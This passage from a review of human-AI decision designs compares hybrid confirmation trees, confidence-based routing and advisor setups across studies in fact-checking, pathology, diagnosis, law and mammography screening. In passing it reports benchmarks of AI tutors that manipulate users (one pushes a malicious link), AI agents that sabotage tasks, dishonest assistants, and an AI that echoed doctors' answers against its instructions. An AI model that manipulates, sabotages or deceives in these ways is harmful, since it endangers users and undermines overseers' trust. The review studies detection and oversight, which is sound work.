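The reliance rates are less certain than the accuracy figures. In four of the datasets (the beer, book and hotel reviews and the headlines), different people worked with and without the AI, so there was no initial judgement to compare with the final decision. The researchers inferred switching from the difference between the groups. For example, if 60% of people without the AI disagreed with its answer to a case, and 42% of people with its advice did, they would infer that 30% of those who would have disagreed (18 of every 60) had switched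 to the AI's answer.

When everyone without the AI already agreed with its answer, nobody could switch, but the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero instead of leaving the case out. This makes people look more reluctant to accept advice than they were, probably more so for correct advice, since unanimous agreement is more likely on easy cases. In the two colonoscopy datasets, the same doctors judged each case twice, at least two weeks apart, so some of their answers would have changed even without advice.

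Another problem with the headline data is that the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, although someone who reads "unsure" hasn't received wrong advice in the usual sense. The AI, ChatGPT 3.5, was unsure about 65% of the true headlines.

None of this affects the main accuracy comparison much, but the use of a second person does, because the HCT needed one in 20% to 49% of cases and the advisor design never had one.

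### Advice plus a second person

A fairer test would give the advisor design the same help. The first person would see the AI's advice and could switch, and a second person, who had seen no advice, would decide only when the first still disagreed with the AI.

In the worked example, with independent errors, this design would be right 81.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the HCT. It would need the second person in 28% of cases instead of 39%, because some disagreements end when people accept the advice. With the second person's observed rates of 71% and 47%, this design would be right 78.6% of the time and the HCT 77.9%.

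On these figures, most of the HCT's advantage over ordinary advice comes from the second person, and keeping the first person away from the AI adds nothing. The calculation assumes that the second person does equally well on the disagreements that remain after the advice, which nobody has tested. Independence may also have benefits that a single accuracy figure does not measure. The researchers worry that people who always see an AI's answer will gradually lose their own skills, and a second person would then be a weaker safeguard.

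How much human work the HCT requires also depends on what it replaces. Berger and colleagues found it 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, even though the third person voted only if the first two disagreed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. A clinic that follows them could save work by adopting the HCT, whereas one that uses a single reader would need more human readings.

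### How the HCT differs from MCS

The HCT and MCS both start from independent judgements, and in both the first person can't overrule the result. But the HCT uses only the answers, so it avoids the problems that confidence ratings cause under MCS and needs no past data to relabel those ratings. Under the HCT, at least one person has always chosen the final answer, whereas MCS can select an answer that only the AI gave.

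In exchange, the HCT needs more people and ignores useful information about confidence. Two hesitant people can overrule an AI that is almost certain, even if the AI is usually right when it is that confident. MCS would follow the AI in that case, without needing a second person. Where confidence is informative and comparable between the person and the AI, MCS could approach or exceed the HCT's accuracy with only one person. We can't tell from the ten datasets whether it would, because the researchers didn't test MCS on them.

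## Experiments with AI that outperforms its users

MCS did well in the robot task, where the AI was no more accurate than its users. Many current models are much more accurate than the people they advise, so the AI's answer should be used in most disagreements. A rule then has to identify the few exceptions, and people lose more accuracy by being reluctant to take advice.

### A test with 1,886 questions

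*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the best models. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered facts, science, logic puzzles, long stories and attempts by AI systems to deceive people.

Three to five people answered each question independently and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AI answered each question 20 times. Its final answer was the most common one, and its confidence was the average it had stated when giving that answer. Participants could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI, so the results for people alone may include some help from AI.

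The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI got 98% of them right. They then recalibrated both sides' confidence with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence level with roughly the share of answers at that level that were right, without reversing the order of the levels. The same kind of relabelling repaired System B in the first section. They recalibrated on 40% of the remaining questions and tested the results on the other 952.

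### Four routing rules

A routing rule determines for each question whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Xu and colleagues defined four such rules. The last column of the table shows which answer each rule would use if the AI were 60% confident and the person 65%, with cut-offs of 50% for the AI and 70% for the person.

| Rule | Uses the person's answer when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-threshold | The AI's confidence is below a cut-off | AI |
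| 2-threshold | The AI's confidence is below one cut-off and the person's is above another | AI |
| Compare | The person's confidence is at least as high as the AI's | Person |
| 1-threshold + compare | The AI's confidence is below a cut-off and the person's is at least as high | AI |

"Compare" is MCS with recalibrated confidence and ties going to the person. The last rule is MCS except that once the AI's confidence reaches a cut-off, the AI's answer is used however sure the person is. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the most right answers on the 40% of questions they had set aside. They tested MCS without this cut-off only on the questions where the AI was least confident, so its accuracy on the full test is unknown.

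The next table shows the results for a majority vote of the people who answered each question.

| Questions | People | AI | 1-threshold + compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
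| Very hard specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Manipulative AI tutors (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Dishonest AI assistants (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

No rule scored above 69.3%, which the 2-threshold rule also reached. The gain over the AI was four questions out of 952, three of them fact-lookup questions and one a science question. The gain on the science question is doubtful because the right answer to every GPQA question was the first option listed, which may have helped people who were guessing.

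The study was much too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. The researchers estimated its statistical power at 5.4%, so if the true gain were that size, a study this small would find a significant result about one time in 18, compared with one time in 20 if the rule had no effect. They had planned for the larger gain found in an earlier fact-checking study led by Rishub Jain, in which the AI was right 87.7% of the time, people 80.6% and the two combined 89.3%. The AI's lead over people was seven points in that study and 19 in this one.

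### Why the rules found so few of the AI's mistakes

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that followed people on exactly these questions and the AI on the rest would have answered about 78% correctly. By subtraction, the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%, so when only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times out of four.

Xu and colleagues also blame the AI's confidence, which they found to be similar for right and wrong answers, but their figures are more mixed. In an analysis of 191 questions from all eight sources, the best measure of the AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC2 = 0.81), although some of that may reflect differences in difficulty between the sources.

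A bigger problem is that the AI's low confidence mostly picked out questions that were hard for everyone. The AI was right on 37.7% of the questions where it was least confident, but a majority of people was right on only 35.2% of them. To beat the AI, a rule has to identify the questions where people do better, and the AI's confidence helps little with that. The person's own confidence could help, but it was also a weak guide. Even after recalibration, its average squared error was 0.222, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%.

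On the three sources about deception, the AI's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones no better than chance (AUROC2 of about 0.5). Results from System A show that recalibration can't fix this.

The paper nevertheless considers deception a promising area for combining people and AI, because their errors overlap least there. On SHADE-Arena, where the task was to judge whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, people and AI disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. But one was right 42% of the time and the other 58%, so they would have disagreed on about half even if their errors were unrelated. About two-thirds of the transcripts contained sabotage, so answering "suspicious" every time would have been more accurate than either.

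### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

The researchers also tried giving people advice on the questions where the AI was least confident. In a concurrent advisor design, another 46 people saw each question together with the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual answers to the 122 test questions in this group.

| | People alone | People shown two answers |
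|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The AI alone was right on 37.7% of questions, so people with advice scored higher by less than one question. About two-thirds of their improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The improvement on the other questions could be due to chance. The accuracy of majority votes rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, because voting had already removed some individual mistakes.

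Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of answers still followed its suggestion, and only 22% of those were right, compared with 29% of the answers that rejected it. However, the experiment didn't record initial judgements, so these figures can't show whether people gave up right answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with advice were, if anything, more accurate than people without it. Some people may have abandoned right answers, but others must have gained at least as many, perhaps because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct. The researchers noticed that people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

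In a third arrangement, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, left those it was unsure about to a person and then combined the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, where accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people and 30% for the AI. It failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make a user click on a malicious link. The model split the question about this conversation into ten smaller ones about gardening and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

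### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A designer can measure how well people do at each level of the AI's confidence, instead of comparing two levels of confidence. The AI then decides at the levels where it does better than people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this approach on fact-checking.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each judged 30 statements and earned more for accurate answers. Next to each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no web access in this experiment. Participants could look things up and learned the right answer after judging each statement.

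If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, following the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with V(x), the accuracy of people who had seen that probability:

| AI's probability of "true" | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw it, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
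| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. Based on these estimates, the best policy is to use the AI's answer outside the range without consulting people, and to have people judge the statements within it.

The shape of V(x) implied that showing those people the AI's probability was best, although it might make them careless. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%.

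The researchers tested the policies on about 2,000 new participants:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

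Dividing the statements between the AI and people achieved complementarity, while giving people advice on every statement did not. Dividing them also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, advice on the rest made almost no difference, because a probability near 50% is little help to people. Advice added just as little overall in Xu's study, where the best result was 69.3% both with and without it.

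### How this policy mixes the two designs

When the AI is confident about a statement, a fixed rule chooses the answer and nobody can overrule it, as in a collaborator design. But no person judges those statements, so there is no disagreement for the rule to settle. On the rest, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, as in an advisor design. This is similar to what Xu and colleagues call a 1-threshold rule, with advice for the people who judge the remaining cases.

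Unlike MCS, this policy doesn't use people's confidence, so nobody can gain influence by overstating it. Its weakness is that no one looks for mistakes the AI makes confidently. That risk is reasonable when the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, as it did for these statements, but it would not be for SHADE-Arena, where GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

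MCS also uses how sure the person is about each case, which this policy ignores. That information seems to have helped little here. The researchers estimated the best possible classifier from the AI's and people's probabilities, and its accuracy was 75.3%, barely above 74.9%. However, people gave their probabilities after seeing the AI's, so independent initial judgements might have added more.

### Overconfidence rather than distrust

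People who saw a confident prediction would have done better to follow it every time. Those who didn't might have given the AI's information too little weight or their own too much. To separate these two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's probability with people who didn't, and estimated from this how participants combined their own information with the AI's.

A simple version of their model uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and grow as a probability approaches certainty:

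log-odds of final estimate = c × log-odds from own information + b × log-odds from the AI

If true and false statements are equally common, and a person's own information is independent of the AI's assessment, both should get a weight of 1. The researchers estimated the weight on people's own information (c) at 1.6 and the weight on the AI's assessment (b) at 0.8. Suppose someone's own information points to a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's assessment is 75%. With weights of 1, the combined probability is 56%, so the best answer is "true". With the estimated weights, it is 38%, so the person answers "false".

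Correcting the excessive weight people put on their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting the weight they put on the AI's information would have added only 0.1 points. The same overconfidence was more directly visible in people's answers, where 16% of the statements they called certainly true were false and 29% of those they called certainly false were true.

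This fits part of Yaniv's account, in which people overvalue an opinion when they know the reasons behind it. It also suggests that telling users how good an AI is may improve their decisions less than showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain. Under MCS without recalibration, such people would do even more damage, because a person who claims certainty overrides an AI with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%.

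Professionals may differ. An earlier study of radiologists, co-authored by Agarwal, estimated that they weighted their own information about right (c = 0.87) and largely neglected the AI's (b = 0.26). Both groups under-responded to the AI, but for opposite reasons, so training that helps one group might not help the other.

### Quiz players who choose when to rely on an AI

In both studies, the researchers decided when people saw the AI's advice. Quiz competitions at the University of Maryland leave more of that choice to the players. Jordan Boyd-Graber, a computer scientist who helps run them, says in Terp's *Can AI and People Play Nice* that computers now answer quiz questions more accurately than even good human players.

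Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* describes a competition held in June 2025. A host reads questions aloud, and players on two teams can buzz in with an answer at any time. The people on each team choose an AI teammate that can also buzz in. If it buzzes in too readily and gets answers wrong, they can mute it for the rest of the game.

Choosing or muting an AI teammate is a delegation decision, because players decide whether to let it answer before they know what it will say. In an adoption decision, people see the AI's answer first and then decide whether to use it.

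Adoption is the final step of an advisor design. In both delegation and a collaborator design, the AI's answer counts without anyone reviewing it first, but in delegation a person rather than a fixed rule hands over the decision.

To delegate well, people need to know what kinds of question an AI is good at. Suppose half the questions are about science and half about poetry. An AI gets 90% of the science questions and 60% of the poetry questions right, while an expert gets 50% and 80%. The AI is better overall, at 75% against 65%, but the expert can reach 85% by delegating only the science questions. Deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer instead requires people to recognise whether that particular answer is right. An expert who couldn't recall a poet's name may recognise it immediately when the AI suggests it.

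Quizzes also suit this kind of teamwork because, when players race to answer, a team benefits if either partner knows the answer early, even if both would have reached it eventually. Players also find out straight away whether an answer was right.

### What changes as models improve

Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to project how their policies would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in mid-2026. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-4o on 5,000 statements. The GPT-4o figures differ from the test results because they are based on the first group of participants, who were slightly more accurate.

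| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final decision in every case would have gained 0.8 points with GPT-4o but would lose 3.4 with the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefit of leaving only some cases to people also almost disappears with the better model. The projection assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from, so the loss doesn't depend on a "dominance trap", in which a stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

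That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People who used a better model for months might learn to follow it more, which would reduce the loss. But the few statements on which a strong model still has low confidence may be harder for people than those on which GPT-4o had low confidence. The low-confidence questions in Xu's study were hard for both people and the model, and if the same holds here, people should decide fewer than 13.9% of the cases.

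The 86.4% also understates the newer model's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, the model made real errors on only about 5% of the statements, which leaves people very little to correct.

The small gain in Xu's study is likely to shrink for the same reason. On the fact questions, people beat the AI only on simple look-ups, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, and a better model with web search should answer most of these. It is harder to predict whether the AI's confidence would become a better guide. The evidence that it failed on deception comes from only one model. A newer model might be less confident when it is wrong, or it might make fewer mistakes but be just as confident in them.

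People's overconfidence should change less, because it concerns how they treat their own information. But the evidence for this overconfidence comes from amateurs working with one model, GPT-4o.

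## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Professionals have more practice and more at stake than the amateur fact-checkers, but often less time. Several recent studies tested professionals or trainees on tasks from their own work. One followed radiologists who used an AI in a national screening programme.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because the test can miss mutations if there are too few. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with a working AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI was very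 accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of the person's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The weights come from a regression that predicts the final estimate from the person's own estimate and the AI's. Over all images they were 0.55 and 0.44 respectively, so final estimates fell a little closer to the person's own. Yaniv's students gave advice a weight of only about 0.27.

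The two-week gap makes the 0.44 hard to interpret. A pathologist who ignored the AI and looked at the image afresh wouldn't repeat the old estimate exactly. The new estimate would tend to resemble the AI's because both depend on the same cells, and this resemblance would appear as influence in the regression. The true influence is therefore probably smaller than 0.44, but no group did the second round without the AI, so we don't know by how much.

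Time pressure raises a similar problem, because an estimate made in ten seconds is less reliable and so predicts the later one less well. Some of its weight would shift to the AI's estimate even if people gave the AI no more attention than before. Rosbach and colleagues also found that a separate measure of reliance rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, but this measure uses the same first estimates.

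The researchers counted harmful changes using the 25% threshold that one type of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of 560 decisions (7%), a person moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 decisions, a person moved from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. Although the estimates became more accurate on average, changes across the threshold were harmful slightly more often than they were helpful. The 7% is a share of all decisions, not only those in which someone could have given up a right answer for wrong advice, so it isn't comparable with the over-reliance rates in earlier sections.

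Harmful changes were equally common with and without the time limit. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it), although each figure is based on only 19 decisions. More experienced people relied on the AI less, which reduces the effect of its mistakes but also of its good advice.

### Five ways to combine doctors and an AI

The pathologists saw the AI's estimate together with the image. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared this arrangement with four others, which they call protocols:

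| Protocol | Steps | What settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure | A person judges the case without any AI. | The person |
| Traditional | A person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides. | The person |
| Inhibition | A person answers, sees the AI's answer, then keeps or changes their own. | The person |
| Displacement | This is the hybrid confirmation tree under another name: a second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree. | A rule |
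| Replacement | The AI's answer counts. | A rule |

The traditional and inhibition protocols are advisor designs in the concurrent and human-first orders. None of the protocols uses confidence to settle disagreements, so the study doesn't test MCS.

The researchers applied the protocols to four diagnostic tasks. The human-first data overlap with the seven clinical studies discussed earlier, so they don't independently confirm those results.

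| Task and participants | Person alone | AI alone | Traditional | Inhibition | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, 14 radiologists | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG), 44 medical professionals | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays, 16 orthopaedists | 79% | 78% | – | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy, 256 specialists and trainees | 77% | 82% | – | 80% | 85% |

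Displacement had the highest accuracy on three tasks but did worse than the AI alone on ECGs. The main reason is the second person's accuracy. People working alone were right only 54% of the time on ECGs, so asking another person was little better than chance. The formula for the hybrid confirmation tree predicts 64% accuracy for ECGs, close to the observed 63%. For knee scans, where people alone were right 76% of the time, it predicts 87%, matching the observed accuracy.

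That formula assumes independent errors. In the knee study the AI was simulated, and its mistakes may not have fallen on the scans that radiologists find hard. In endoscopy, Cabitza and colleagues predicted 89% for displacement and observed 85%, which suggests that the errors overlapped more there.

The 82% for the traditional protocol on ECGs is surprisingly high. If people were right 54% of the time, the AI 70%, and their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 86% of the ECGs. To reach 82%, people would have had to choose the right answer in nearly every disagreement. More likely, the group using this protocol was better at reading ECGs. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, but the traditional group gave no initial judgements, so nobody can check this.

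The traditional protocol also beat inhibition by seven points on the knee scans. Each radiologist there used both protocols, but on different scans, some of which may have been easier. Other experiments found little difference in accuracy between the two orders, so the gaps of seven and 16 points need confirmation before a hospital relies on them.

The case for displacement also has a statistical weakness. The researchers simulated displacement by drawing pairs of people and cases at random from the recorded answers, and no doctor actually worked under it. They calculated the margin of error from the number of draws, so a longer simulation would shrink it without adding any doctors or scans. The claim that displacement was significantly better on knee scans and endoscopy is therefore weaker than it sounds.

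Cabitza and colleagues propose choosing a protocol from three numbers: the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and "appropriate reliance", a measure of how well people respond to the AI's advice. Their formulas identified the most accurate protocol on all four tasks. But with the reported numbers, the formula for inhibition gives accuracies that differ from the observed ones by 7 to 12 points on three of the tasks. This is partly because the formula treats appropriate reliance as a share of disagreements, although the measure is defined as a share of all cases and counts some agreements.

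The protocols also require different amounts of human work. When a radiologist and the AI agree on 68% of knee scans, displacement needs 132 human judgements per 100 scans. The researchers count 200 for inhibition, two per scan, although reconsidering one's own answer usually takes less time than a fresh reading by someone else.

### A language model as first or second opinion

The protocols in that comparison treat the AI's answer as fixed. A language model can instead read a doctor's reasoning and respond to it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work in this way. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of two arms:

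- **AI as first opinion (27 doctors, 108 cases).** The doctor pasted the case into the system and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering.
- **AI as second opinion (43 doctors, 146 cases).** The doctor answered with the help of ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answer into the system, and could then revise the answer.

In both arms, the system could also produce a table of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision, so both arms are advisor designs. Graders who didn't know which arm an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The scores below are therefore shares of the available points, not of correct diagnoses.

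| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median. Neither arm beat the AI, so there was no complementarity. However, the AI's lead wasn't statistically significant, and its score came from only 30 responses.

The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors in the second-opinion arm. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so part of the seven-point gain in that arm may come from reconsidering alone. The three-point difference between the arms could be due to chance, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion arm scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

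The AI's advice sometimes made doctors' answers worse. In the second-opinion arm, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctor saw the AI's response, though it rose in 52.

The doctors also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's answer when forming its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the first-opinion cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which reuses data from this trial and adds simulated cases, describes the effect of a doctor's reasoning on an AI as sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful.

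An AI that echoes the doctor's judgement is a poor second opinion, because its agreement adds little evidence. This would cause more trouble in a collaborator design, because MCS and the hybrid confirmation tree act only on disagreements and so would not catch a mistake the AI had echoed. A designer can avoid this by having the AI answer in a separate session that contains nothing the doctor has written.

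### Law students reviewing default judgments

Legal work provides a test outside medicine. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can issue a default judgment for the creditor, but it is supposed to check first that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, spending about four minutes on each.

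Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, collaborated with judges and attorneys from the court to build an assistant for this work. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its recommendation. The researchers tested it with 66 law students after 80 minutes of training. Half of the task was searching a file, which averaged 55 pages, for facts such as the date of the last payment. A randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations together with the case, while the other students worked without them. Both groups made the final decisions themselves.

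Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were correct about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for students without it and 93% for the assistant alone. They also took 26% less time. Their lead over the assistant alone would be complementarity, but it wasn't statistically significant.

These accuracy figures hide what the students were getting right. Most files met most requirements, so approving every requirement without opening a file would also have been right 94% of the time. It is more informative to look at defects and false alarms separately. The following counts are reconstructed from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report for 204 reviews in each group:

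| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects found, out of 89 | about 67 | about 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected | about 145 | about 75 |

The assistant's main benefit was halving the number of false alarms. It also helped people find more defects, but that improvement was smaller. Someone who approved everything would have raised no false alarms but found no defects.

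The quotations probably helped because they made the advice quick to check. A student can confirm a payment date in a highlighted line far faster than they can find the line themselves. This resembles the photograph experiments, where people could look again for the object the AI had suggested. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

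Court staff might respond differently from the students in the experiment, because they know the task better but have less than five minutes per case, while the students had ten. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed the use of an AI at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The analysis covered about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists.

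The AI has two functions. It tags more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also has a safety net for the roughly 1.5% of examinations that it considers highly suspicious, which works as follows:

1. The radiologist reads the mammograms without seeing any warning from the AI.
2. If the radiologist also finds the examination suspicious, the safety net stays silent.
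3. If the radiologist judges it unsuspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area.
4. The radiologist looks again and either accepts the alert or rejects it.

The safety net is an advisor design in which the radiologist judges first, but it gives advice only when the AI has high confidence in a reading that differs from the radiologist's. It never prompts a radiologist to reconsider a suspicious finding.

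The alert appeared 2,233 times among the 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using the AI. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. These cancers made up 12% of all those found in this group. The second radiologist might have noticed some of them without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have been missed.

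Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Researchers cannot tell whether those rejections were correct, or calculate how often the radiologists over-relied or under-relied on the safety net, until they know which of these women developed cancer in the following two to three years.

The next table compares women screened with and without the AI. The adjusted figures account for differences in which radiologists read the mammograms and in how many examinations the AI had tagged as normal.

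| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while recalls didn't differ significantly. This amounted to one extra cancer per 1,000 women. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the extra diagnoses may have led to unnecessary treatment.

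### What the self-selection leaves uncertain

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the AI's software for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI's software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This left more of the suspicious examinations in the group without the AI.

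Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and changed their analysis to correct for it. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. They also tested the method on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found almost none (0.8%). This eases concerns about bias from the tag and from differences between radiologists, but the correction can't account for any radiologist who glanced at an image, thought it looked difficult and then switched programs.

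The recall rates deserve the most caution. Without adjustment, women in the AI group were 16% more likely to be recalled, although more of their examinations had the "normal" tag. After adjustment, they were less likely to be recalled, probably because the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled more women in general. The conclusion that the AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

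The counts also roughly indicate whether the "normal" tag made radiologists careless. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. About 5% of the examinations that the AI considered normal went to a consensus conference, whether or not radiologists read them with the AI, so they weren't simply approving whatever it had tagged. However, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these examinations with the AI and 0.23 without it. These rates are based on only 45 cancers, and the difference could be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose to read with the AI.

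The researchers also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read any of the examinations tagged as normal. They would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the AI. However, they would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite the tag.

Such a rule also depends on its cut-off. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where its results didn't affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's cut-off. If the cut-off is outdated, radiologists using an advisor design may notice that the alerts have become unreliable, but when a rule closes cases unread, nobody sees them.

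### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

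- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

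These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and the trade association Leaseurope reports a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight requirements for stand-alone systems stay the same. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* as a delay with little real change.

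An advisor design fits Article 14 easily, at least on paper, because the person can always reject the AI's answer. A strict collaborator design is harder to reconcile with it. If a bank uses MCS for loan applications, a loan officer who is less confident than the AI can't reverse the result. If nobody else at the bank can either, the system appears to break the requirement. This reading is untested because the duty has not yet taken effect.

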